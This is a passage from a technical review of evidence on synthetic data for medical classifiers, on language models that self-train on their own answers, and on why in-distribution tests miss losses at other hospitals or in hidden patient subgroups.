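Synthetic data can improve accuracy at unseen hospitals when a generator trained on real patients makes one batch of images and a separate classifier learns from them. The best evidence comes from chest X-rays, where accuracy rose at hospitals that had contributed no training data. However, He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding synthetic X-rays, and results for clinical text are mixed.

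These studies use one model to generate the data and a different one to learn from them, so they are not self-training in the strict sense. Because there is no parent model, the comparison is with a classifier trained only on real data. The studies are still relevant because the generator often learned from the same patients as the classifier and could have passed on any bias in their records.

### Steering a generator towards rare groups

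In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, on three kinds of medical image. They also gave the models each labelled image's diagnosis and, in some versions, the hospital or the patient's sex, age or skin tone. For unlabelled images, they filled these fields with zeros.

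To steer the finished generator, they requested equal numbers of images from each group while keeping each disease as common as before. If 90% of melanoma photographs show women, for example, the generator can produce equal numbers of men and women with melanoma without making melanoma more common overall. The classifier then minimised

r · (average loss on real images) + (1 − r) · (average loss on synthetic images),

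where r is the share of real images. They chose r on validation data.

| | Lymph-node tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the outside test sites in the generator's training | None | None | Unlabelled images |
| Steering in the main result | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and a demographic trait |
| Share of real images, r | 50% | 0% | 25% |
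| Relative gain at an outside site | 48.5% in accuracy | 5.2% in AUROC | 63.5% in sensitivity to three skin cancers |

The tissue result is less impressive than it looks. The test used the same patches from hospital 5 as WILDS 2.0, and the baseline trained without any distortion of its images. Compared with a classifier that trained with random colour changes, the gain was only 3.2%. Together the two figures imply that colour changes alone improved the baseline by about 44%, and that the baseline was at most 67% accurate on a test where guessing scores 50%. The generator had also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled patches that the classifier never used, though all of them came from the training hospitals. (Noisy Student's gain at hospital 5 relied on unlabelled patches from hospital 5 itself.)

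The chest X-ray experiment is a cleaner test because the generator and classifier learned from 201,055 Stanford images and saw none of the 17,723 NIH images used for outside testing. A classifier trained only on synthetic images had a higher average AUROC at NIH than the baseline trained on real images. The gap in AUROC between men and women shrank by 0.031, or 44.6%, even though the generator was not conditioned on sex. The benefit varied by disease, with AUROC rising by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but hardly at all for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The generator had one small advantage because it trained on X-rays with uncertain labels, which the classifier's training set left out.

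For skin photographs, the outside sites in Australia and Colombia were unseen only in the weaker sense, because the generator had access to their unlabelled images. Ktena and colleagues created a rare group by keeping at most 100 labelled images from one sex. Steered synthetic images then raised sensitivity by 27.3% on images from the training source and by 63.5% in Australia. They also made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller in Australia. The sex that was rare in training was the more common one in the Australian test, so the shortage did more harm there and the synthetic images helped more.

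It is less clear why the images help. Ktena and colleagues suggest that they are unusually typical examples of a disease. Among more than 15,000 real photographs, only five showed a melanoma that doctors had diagnosed with high confidence, whereas the generator could produce many clear examples. They also found that synthetic images made the classifier's representations of different sites more similar. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because RandAugment, a distortion method, increased it even more without improving cancer detection in Australia. The synthetic images helped even though dermatologists judged only about half of a sample good enough to diagnose.

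### Half a million generated X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, tested synthetic X-rays at more hospitals and compared several ways of using them. They built their generator, RoentGen-v2, by further training Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model, on X-rays and reports from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Each prompt gave a patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's conclusion. They wrote eight prompts for every report in the training set, covering two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and varied the age by up to five years. After filtering, they had 565,154 synthetic images to go with 66,760 real ones.

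They trained classifiers on real images only, on synthetic images only, on a mixture of the two, or by pre-training on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones. The table gives averages over eight labels. The last two columns use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the sick patients with few false alarms. Its chance level equals the share of patients with the disease, so these figures are comparable only within a row.

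| Test hospital | AUROC, real | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, mixed | AUROC, synthetic then real | AUPRC, real | AUPRC, synthetic then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (home) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.316 | 0.360 |
| Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.284 | 0.324 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| Alicante, Spain (PadChest) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
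| Hanoi, Vietnam (VinDr) | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.225 | 0.258 |

Adding synthetic images to the training data made no difference to AUROC in Boston but raised it at three of the four outside sites. Training on synthetic images alone lowered AUROC in Boston and raised it at the same three sites. A developer who tested only in Boston would have rejected both methods. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch showed the reverse pattern in the WILDS tumour test.

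Pre-training on synthetic images and then training on real ones gave the highest score at every site, although at Stanford it scored barely higher than mixing the two. The gains over real data alone are too large to be explained by the choice of test images. But the confidence intervals come from resampling those images, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

Moroianu and colleagues also found that a pre-trained classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match one trained on all 66,760. A hospital with only 10,000 images might not get the same result, because the generator had already learned from the full set. The generator had also learned from the radiologists' written conclusions, while the classifiers received only labels.

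The make-up of the synthetic set may also have contributed to the gain. By one count, only 17% of its images were normal, while 51% of the real training images were labelled "no finding". Moroianu and colleagues say they kept disease prevalence the same, so the two counts may use different definitions. If the synthetic set did contain more disease, the extra examples of disease could account for part of the improvement.

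Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that synthetic data can help. *CLUE* (2025) reports better results on an outside image collection after adding 2,700 synthetic images to 2,700 real ones. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, adding synthetic X-rays raised AUROC by about 2% to 4% for several models and improved their calibration. However, some of the largest gains in that paper were on a synthetic test set, which is poor evidence of accuracy on real patients.

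### Which patients gained, and what the filter removed

Pre-training on synthetic images raised AUROC for nearly every group that Moroianu and colleagues examined. AUROC rose for all eight combinations of sex and age in Boston, at Stanford, at NIH and in Alicante. It also rose for all eight combinations of sex and race at Stanford and for seven of the eight in Boston. AUROC for Asian women in Boston did not change significantly, but only 166 of the test images there showed Asian women, so a modest gain would have been hard to detect.

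The gap between groups can widen even when every group improves. In Alicante, the difference in AUROC between the best and worst combinations of sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315, though this change was within the margin of error. The gap narrowed from 0.210 to 0.168 at NIH and from 0.114 to 0.085 at Stanford.

Moroianu and colleagues measured how often the model labelled sick patients "no finding", then compared the patient groups with the highest and lowest rates. Pre-training on synthetic images narrowed the gap between these groups in all six comparisons, by 15.5% to 22.9%, but in Alicante it was still 49 percentage points, down from 60. Training only on synthetic images left the smallest gaps between sex and age groups, but gave a lower AUROC than pre-training at every hospital.

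Moroianu and colleagues filtered the images using separate classifiers, trained on real X-rays, to estimate each generated patient's sex, race and age. They kept an image only if the estimated sex and race matched the prompt and the estimated age was within seven years of the prompt's. They dropped a prompt after three failed retries, which removed 58,558 of 623,712 prompts (9.4%), almost all because the estimated race didn't match.

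Almost all the dropped prompts were for Asian patients. That group lost about 58,000 prompts, or 37% of its total, while the other three groups together lost about 500. The generator had trained on only 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients, and filtering its images cannot add variety that they lack. The filter may even have reduced variety by keeping only the images that a race classifier scored as typical.

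The filter also didn't check for disease. In a separate test on generated images, an existing classifier recognised the requested diseases with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 on real X-rays. Some synthetic images therefore probably showed the wrong disease or none.

### Clinical notes from another hospital

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, trained models to find mentions of six social circumstances in clinical notes: employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support. Only 3% of the 29,869 training sentences contained one, and just 20 concerned housing. To add examples, they asked GPT-3.5 to write 100 sentences for each category, then another 100 for each modelled on the first batch. The models they trained were different from GPT-3.5, mostly smaller ones from the Flan-T5 family.

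The score for each category is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are correct) and recall (the share of true mentions that the model finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so a category with three sentences counts as much as one with thousands. The table shows the best model for finding any mention and the best model for finding only adverse circumstances, such as unemployment.

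| Test notes | Any mention, real only | Any mention, with synthetic | Adverse, real only | Adverse, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy patients, same source as training | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Immunotherapy patients, same hospital system | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Intensive-care patients, another hospital system | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Synthetic sentences helped or made no difference within the hospital system and slightly reduced performance outside it, though the reduction is well within the margin of error. For any mention at the other hospital system, the confidence intervals run from 0.49 to 0.63 without synthetic sentences and from 0.49 to 0.61 with them. The paper gives a p-value below 0.01, but this seems to come from comparing thousands of resamples of the same notes, which can make a trivial difference look significant.

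Rare categories also distort the average. The outside notes contain only three sentences about transport and three about housing. The F1 for transport fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the F1 for housing rose from 0 to 0.24. Without these two categories, the average still falls, from 0.70 to 0.67, because the model got worse at recognising parents of young children, a category with only 27 sentences.

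A German study found a much larger loss. In *Applicability of Models Trained on Generated Clinical German Datasets on Out-domain Data*, Şerbetçi and Leser tested a model that had learned to find diagnoses and medications entirely from sentences written by another language model. On real discharge summaries from two cancer departments, its F1 was 0.33 for diagnoses and 0.50 for medications. A model trained on real summaries scored 0.80 and 0.93, though it had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same collection.

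Many of the errors arose because every synthetic sentence mentioned a medicine, so the model had no training examples without one. It marked 74% of words with consecutive capital letters, such as "CT", as a diagnosis or medication, when only 1% were. Adding real summaries to the training data fixed this problem but gave no real gain over training on the real summaries alone.

### What separates gains from losses

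The successful studies differ from the collapse experiments in several ways at once, and few comparisons change only one of them.

**Number of generations.** None of the successful studies trained a generator on its own output, so a mistake in the synthetic images could reach the classifier but not another generator. The collapse experiments covered several generations but did not test a classifier at an outside hospital, so it is only a reasonable inference that further rounds would erase the gains at NIH or Stanford. Guevara and colleagues came closest to a second round when they had GPT-3.5 imitate its own sentences, and their best models used both batches. But they never retrained GPT-3.5 on those sentences.

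Moroianu and colleagues compared training on a mix of real and synthetic images with pre-training on synthetic images and finishing on real ones, but the two classifiers also had different starting weights. The mixed classifier began with weights trained on ordinary photographs, while the pre-trained one began from scratch on synthetic X-rays. A fair test would use the same starting weights for both. The order probably matters, since real images made up only about 11% of the mix but all of the final stage after pre-training. In the German study, however, the order made almost no difference.

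Training doesn't have to finish on real data, either. Ktena and colleagues got their best X-ray results with a classifier trained on no real images. However, their generator had been trained on real examples of the task, while the German model's generator worked from a few handwritten sentences based on clinical text. This suggests that real data are needed at some stage, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

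The skin experiments come closest to isolating the effect of balancing. Repeating real images of the rare group narrowed the gap between the sexes only slightly, while steered synthetic images narrowed it far more in Australia, so balance alone doesn't explain the result. Balancing also isn't necessary for improvement, since the X-ray gains at NIH occurred without demographic steering.

In *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) added synthetic records of Black patients with sepsis until there were as many Black as white patients, then trained a model to predict high blood lactate, a sign of severe illness. AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.620 for Black patients and fell from 0.652 to 0.643 for white patients, a drop within the margin of error. They tested the model on patients from the same database, so whether the benefit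 would carry over to another hospital is unknown.

**Filtering** is the least tested condition. Moroianu and colleagues took all their synthetic training images from the same balanced and filtered set, so we can't tell from their results what filtering or balancing contributed. Ktena and colleagues improved results at NIH without a comparable demographic filter.

A generator may have information that the classifier's training data don't contain. Ktena and colleagues' skin-image generator was trained on data that included unlabelled images from the test sites, and Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of ordinary pictures before any X-rays. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, removed this advantage by training each generator only on the classifier's own training images. Across six datasets, two of them medical, synthetic images sometimes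 raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Ordinary distortions achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps, much as colour changes did for the tissue images.

Their theory helps explain the mixed results. Let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated data assign to the same set of labelled images. A classifier's error rates on the two kinds of data can differ by at most d. With α synthetic images for every real one, its error rate on the mixture can therefore differ from its error rate on real data by at most

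α / (1 + α) · d.

With equal numbers and a distance of 0.1, that is five percentage points. The gain also can't exceed the gap between the real-only classifier and the best classifier of the same type. On two of the photograph collections, the most accurate type of network did gain the least.

Kua and Song tested only on images from the same source as the training data. At a new hospital, the relevant distance is between the generated data and that hospital's patients. A generator can misrepresent the patient mix in Boston and still help at Stanford, where 11% of the test images are of Asian patients, compared with under 4% of the Boston training images. This could explain why mixing in synthetic X-rays helped at Stanford but not in Boston, though nobody measured the distances.

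No experiment compared the same medical generator with and without outside information, so the contribution of that information can only be inferred. Kua and Song do cite studies of ordinary photographs in which real images from a generator's pre-training data worked at least as well as its synthetic images. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that synthetic data is a poor fit for many of its proposed uses.

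*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) relies much more on outside information. The study trained classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and CT scans only on images from Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, then tested them on real datasets. It concludes that such images can complement real ones, but that developers should also check calibration and have clinicians review the results, since ranking patients well doesn't establish clinical value.

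## Do language models that learn from their own answers get worse in other domains?

Some language models that learned from their own answers got worse in other domains, and others got better. There is more evidence that such models usually give less varied answers afterwards, and that after enough rounds many become less accurate on the task they practise. The experiments covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and none involved training a medical model.

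### What comes from outside the loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human labelling or correction. The definition allows outside parts, such as an automatic checker. These matter because a model's own answers alone can't reveal that it always makes the same mistake.

In the most common loop, the model generates solutions and trains on the ones that match an answer key or pass a set of tests. Each check adds outside information, but at most one bit per solution (right or wrong). Some versions also use the wrong solutions. For example, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of solutions to favour the correct one over the wrong one.

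Reinforcement learning uses the result of the check as a reward, r. A popular version called GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question:

score = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r).

If two of eight answers are right, the right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero, so the model gets no training signal from that question.

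Without an answer key, developers can use a majority vote. For example, the model answers a question eight times, and developers treat the most common answer as correct, much like a pseudo-label. If three answers are right and the other five all differ, the right answer wins and training makes it more likely. But if four of the five wrong answers agree, that answer wins and training makes the right one less likely. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the vote alone, because it adds no outside information.

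R-Zero goes further by letting the model write the questions too. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how it works. One copy of the model, the challenger, poses problems, and another, the solver, answers each one several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger's reward is

min(s, 1 − s),

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which suggests a problem that is hard but solvable. The solver then trains on its own majority answers to problems of medium difficulty.

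Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, derive a limit for loops with no outside signal. Let P_t be the model after round t, X the ability it is supposed to acquire, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X).

Training a language model on its own answers can't give it new information, but it can raise accuracy by making better use of the information the model already has. For example, a vote among eight answers can produce a reliable answer even when only three of them are right. Training can add information if it also uses an answer key or new data.

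### More accurate, less varied

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) tested self-training with an answer key on three small open models. Each model first trained on human-written solutions. In every later round, it wrote 50 answers per question and trained on the correct ones, trained on DPO pairs, or alternated between the two. The table gives Mistral-7B's single-answer accuracy in per cent.

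| Task | Before self-training | Correct answers only | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Short Python programs | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

These figures come from the rounds that scored best on the test questions, so they slightly overstate what a developer could expect. The gains on Python are three to nine problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Accuracy generally levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds.

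The answers also became more alike. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and found that variety fell among both right and wrong answers, in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations used.

They also tested whether the models had learned to solve harder problems by giving the first version up to 64 tries at each problem that it had missed and a later version had solved. It solved nearly all of them at least once. In one example, a person has 200 calories left for the day and a 300-gram bag of crisps has five servings of 250 calories each. In the early rounds, the model's main answer was that the person could eat 1,050 grams, but the correct answer, 48 grams, already appeared among its random samples.

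Wu and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly taught the models to choose better among answers they could already produce. The mathematics results support this, but the common-sense results don't, because those questions have only five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) also found that variety fell over six rounds of ordinary self-training, while the share of problems solved within 50 attempts stayed about the same. Its remedy removes unusual, probably poor solutions and then chooses training examples that differ from one another. On GSM8K, this raised the measure of varied wording by 45%, and accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for ordinary self-training. So raising accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety. But more varied wording didn't mean the model could solve more problems. On MATH, 58.6% of problems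 were solved within 50 attempts with the remedy and 60.6% without it.

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even on questions the model has never solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) sampled the same number of answers to a set of mathematics problems from an unchanged model and from a model as GRPO trained it on the true answers. The trained model solved problems faster at first but solved fewer overall, and it tried fewer different answers on the problems it hadn't solved.

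When all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, that question gives no reward signal, so this narrowing must largely come from training on other questions. Song and colleagues call this a transfer of diversity degradation. However, the two models left different questions unsolved, which may account for part of the gap.

One remedy rewards answers that have rarely come up before. If an answer has appeared N times, its bonus is proportional to 1/√N − 0.5, which is positive when N is below four and negative when N is above four. Models trained with this kind of bonus did better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on nearly all the mathematics tests. Without the bonus, one model performed worse overall at step 700 than at step 100, even though it was learning from true answers.

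### When accuracy rises and then falls

R-Zero shows a clear decline on the task it practises. Li and colleagues found that a four-billion-parameter model's average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 before self-training to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth, losing almost all of its gain. An eight-billion-parameter model declined less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and remained above its score of 49.2 before self-training.

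Li and colleagues blame repetitive questions. R-Zero penalises similar wording only within the current batch, so the challenger can reuse old problems or put the same problem in a different story. GPT-4o compared new questions with the closest earlier ones, and the share it classified as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

The self-training method R-Diverse stores questions from all earlier rounds and penalizes new ones that resemble them. To compare questions, it uses a separate model to translate each one into a short program, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as a near-copy of one about cars and wheels. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, and the mathematics average rose to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Without the penalty, the average reached only 49.6. This suggests that repetition causes much of the decline, although R-Diverse also mixes old questions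 into the solver's training.

However, five rounds may be too few to show a decline. Wang and colleagues ran R-Diverse and five other loops for 15 rounds on a model of the same size, and all six eventually got worse. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out MATH problems.

| Loop | Best accuracy | Best round | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0 | 4 | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 | 9 | 36.4 |
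| SPIN | 47.6 | 7 | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 | 9 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 | 9 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 | 8 | 45.5 |

R-Zero peaked much later here than in the experiment by Li and colleagues, so there is no fixed number of safe rounds. It's also unclear whether the final models were worse than the untrained one, because the untrained model's 68% on MATH, reported elsewhere in the paper, evidently comes from a different test procedure.

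The plain loop's accuracy fell furthest, even though Wang and colleagues say they matched its answers to the true ones. They don't make clear how a question the model invented would have a true answer. Its solutions also became less varied as accuracy fell. The share of problems it solved within eight attempts dropped from 75.4% at the peak to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem dropped from 2.6 to 1.4. The model stopped finding some correct answers it used to find, whereas the models in the study by Wu and colleagues had become better at choosing among their answers.

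Wang and colleagues try to predict the decline from the training text. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how surprising it finds the next round's text. The learnable information gain is

C_t = (average surprise per token in round t) − (average surprise per token in round t − 1),

with both averages taken from the small model trained on round t − 1. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.2, the gain is 0.3. If the new round closely resembles the old one, the gain is about zero.

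In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after round 15. Using accuracy on labelled problems to decide when to stop gave 47.0%. The gain measures novelty, not correctness, so it could stay high in a round full of new mistakes.

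### A checker doesn't always prevent a collapse

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models to write code using REINFORCE, a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO, and rewarded them only when the code passed its tests. In one run of a seven-billion-parameter model, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Penalties for moving too far from an earlier version of the model didn't prevent the collapse.

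In the main experiment, Lin chained ten runs of 20 steps each. The untrained model had passed 25% of the held-out Python problems.

| Training | Pass rate at the end | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2% to 18.3% |
| REINFORCE, stopping each run early | 22.2% | 14.1% to 28.0% |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7% to 25.1% |

The model trained with plain REINFORCE scored lower after training than before. The models trained with the other two methods also scored lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. All three methods used the same checker, so the outcome also depends on how the model learns from the checker's results and when training stops.

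The size of the collapse is uncertain because Lin's measurements vary widely. In one series, a model ended its first run with a pass rate of 6% and began the next at 63%, although Lin describes the second run as starting from the first run's checkpoint. The problems may have differed in difficulty, or the rates may come from small batches. After five chained runs, the REINFORCE models scored 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. A larger, untrained model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets, so which model looks better depends on the test set.

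### What happened in other domains

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether self-training lowers accuracy in other domains. They self-trained Mistral-7B on school mathematics (GSM8K) and tested it on the algebra problems in MATH. Over successive rounds, accuracy on the algebra problems fell for the model trained only on correct answers and for the one that alternated between that method and direct preference optimization (DPO). It rose for the model trained with DPO in every round after the first. All three learned from the same answer key, so training on a model's own solutions doesn't inevitably cause the loss.

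MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. To see who benefited, Wu and colleagues calculated

(accuracy at level 1 − accuracy at level 5) / accuracy at level 1.

This gap widened under all three methods, and they conclude that DPO improved easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The ratio alone doesn't prove that, because it can rise even when accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% at level 1 and from 5% to 6% at level 5, the ratio rises from 0.875 to 0.88.

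LLaMA-2-70B, a model ten times larger than Mistral, improved on MATH when it trained on school mathematics with the alternating method that had harmed the smaller model. Larger models may transfer better, as Wu and colleagues suspect, but LLaMA-2-70B was also trained differently, by adjusting only a small set of added weights, which could itself have limited the damage.

Algebra is fairly close to school arithmetic. R-Zero and R-Diverse provide a wider test. Both train only on mathematics problems they generate themselves, and Li and colleagues also tested them on three general benchmarks, two with questions from many academic subjects and one with difficult reasoning puzzles. The averages below are calculated from those scores.

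| Model | Mathematics (7 benchmarks) | General (3 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 42.6 | 21.9 |
| R-Zero, 3 rounds | 49.1 | 29.8 |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | 52.6 | 31.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 49.2 | 29.6 |
| R-Zero, 3 rounds | 54.7 | 33.4 |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | 56.5 | 35.5 |

The general scores rose along with the mathematics scores. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with six self-training methods, averaging five training runs for each. With every method, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on all three general benchmarks, at both model sizes.

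Some of this gain may not come from better reasoning about other subjects. The academic benchmarks include quantitative questions, where practice in mathematics helps directly. A base model without this training may also lose marks for failing to finish its answer in the expected form, which any of these self-training loops could correct. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that self-training on one subject makes a model worse at others.

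Most of these scores come from models near their peak, so they give little evidence of what happens once accuracy starts to fall. Li and colleagues do report enough figures to calculate the change in one case. The larger R-Zero model's general average, which covers other domains, rose from 33.4 after three rounds to 34.6 after five, while its average in mathematics, the domain it practised, fell by 1.6 points.

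Lin's tests outside Python can't show whether self-training makes models worse in other domains. The REINFORCE models passed about 16% of C++ problems after five runs, but there is no C++ score for the untrained seven-billion-parameter model, so this could be a gain or a loss. On prompts in languages other than English, every model scored about zero, so the test could not detect a decline.

### Why medicine is a harder case

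Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals used in self-training from strongest (formal proof checkers) to weakest (a model's opinion of its own work). They found that models improve more where the signal is stronger. Self-training works in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but makes models worse in areas where the answers can't be checked.

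Some medical tasks have answers that can be checked, and others don't. A multiple-choice exam question has an answer key, but a simulated consultation has one only if its author fixed the diagnosis in advance. Even then, the key may not cover whether the model asked the right questions or gave sensible advice. The clinical text models of He and colleagues had no checker.

A majority vote could be particularly risky for a new population. Suppose a model was trained mostly on text about countries where malaria is rare, and a question describes a feverish patient in a region where it is common. The model answers "influenza" five times out of eight and "malaria" three times. The agreement is 0.625, within the 0.3 to 0.8 range that R-Diverse accepts for training. If malaria is the right answer, the model would learn to give it less often. If seven of the eight answers had been "influenza", the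 agreement would be too high and the loop would discard the question, so the mistake would go uncorrected.

An answer key would correct this mistake only if it reflected local patients. The key to an exam written for another country could list the same wrong answer as correct, and the model's accuracy on that exam would still rise.

The loss of variety could also mislead a doctor who asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign that the diagnosis is uncertain. After self-training, the model may give the same diagnosis every time, even for conditions it never learned to recognise.

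## Why do ordinary tests miss the loss, and which tests with labelled cases find it?

An ordinary test scores a model on cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data. It can miss a loss because it contains no patients from elsewhere, because a model influenced the test labels, or because a gain for most patients outweighs a loss for a few. The most direct remedy is to test the parent model and the retrained model on the same real cases from other hospitals. Detecting a five-point drop in accuracy takes about 470 labelled cases. Detecting one for a rare disease or a small patient group takes far more patients.

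### Familiar patients and borrowed labels

Developers usually split their data at random, so the training and test sets share the same scanners, coding habits and mix of patients. In the Camelyon17 experiment, such a test did not show that Pseudo-Label and FixMatch lost accuracy at hospital 5.

Even when models are tested on outside cases, the choice of measure can hide a problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested X-ray models on each other's datasets and found much sharper drops in F1 and AUPRC than in AUROC. One model was the best of its group on its home dataset but had an F1 of only 0.286 on another. The paper describes it as having high sensitivity and almost no specificity, though it prints the two figures the other way round (0.001 and 0.999). A model that flags nearly everyone gets an F1 of 0.286 if about one patient in six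 is ill, and its AUROC could still look fairly good.

Test labels can also hide the loss if the radiologists who produced them saw the model's output. Suppose the parent model misreads 20 of 100 X-rays, and radiologists who see its readings correct ten of the mistakes and sign the other ten. Scored against the signed reports, the parent gets 90%, and so would a perfect model, because the reports still contain ten mistakes. In an extreme case, the language models of He and colleagues predicted their own reports almost perfectly and real ones very badly. To avoid this problem, testers should take labels from readers who haven't seen either model's output, or from something independent of both models, such as a biopsy.

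### What an average hides

Suppose a round of self-training raises accuracy by 3 points for 95% of patients and lowers it by 5 points for the rest. The overall change is

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 5 = +2.6 points.

The small group would have to lose more than 57 points before the overall figure fell at all.

Developers can score the small group separately if they know which patients belong to it, but often nobody has recorded the trait that identifies them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined disease subtypes that the training labels had grouped together.

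| Task | All cases | An easier subtype | A harder subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung on chest X-rays (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.94, with a chest drain | 0.77, without a drain |
| Abnormal limb X-rays (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.98, with metal hardware | 0.76, with worn joints |
| Hip fractures (sensitivity) | 98.1% | 100%, moderately displaced | 90.0%, subtle |

The lung result is the most worrying. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat them, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised cases that doctors had already found. An untreated collapsed lung can kill. If this model labelled training data for a student model, it would probably label many untreated cases as healthy, and the student could get worse at finding them while its overall score rose.

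Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden subtypes. Experts can list subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, but they may leave out the one that matters. A radiologist can instead look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the problem with X-rays without a drain was found, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes to notice. Software can also cluster the cases by the network's internal features and compare error rates between clusters. This worked for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few. It failed for limb X-rays, where the two clusters contained nearly the same mix of subtypes.

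More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups in which medical models fail often don't match the information developers have about patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that clustering may miss failures because networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so their internal features may not separate the images it affects.

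### Models that tie at home

Two models trained in exactly the same way can have the same score on familiar data but different scores on unfamiliar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. A test on that data then gives no reason to prefer one of these models over another, and the developer gets one of them by chance.

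They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. The models differed only in the random starting values used in the last stage of training. Their AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and small sets produce more variation by chance, but a statistical test suggested that set size didn't fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

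The effect can be much larger for ordinary photographs. Among 50 copies of one network, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points on unaltered photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

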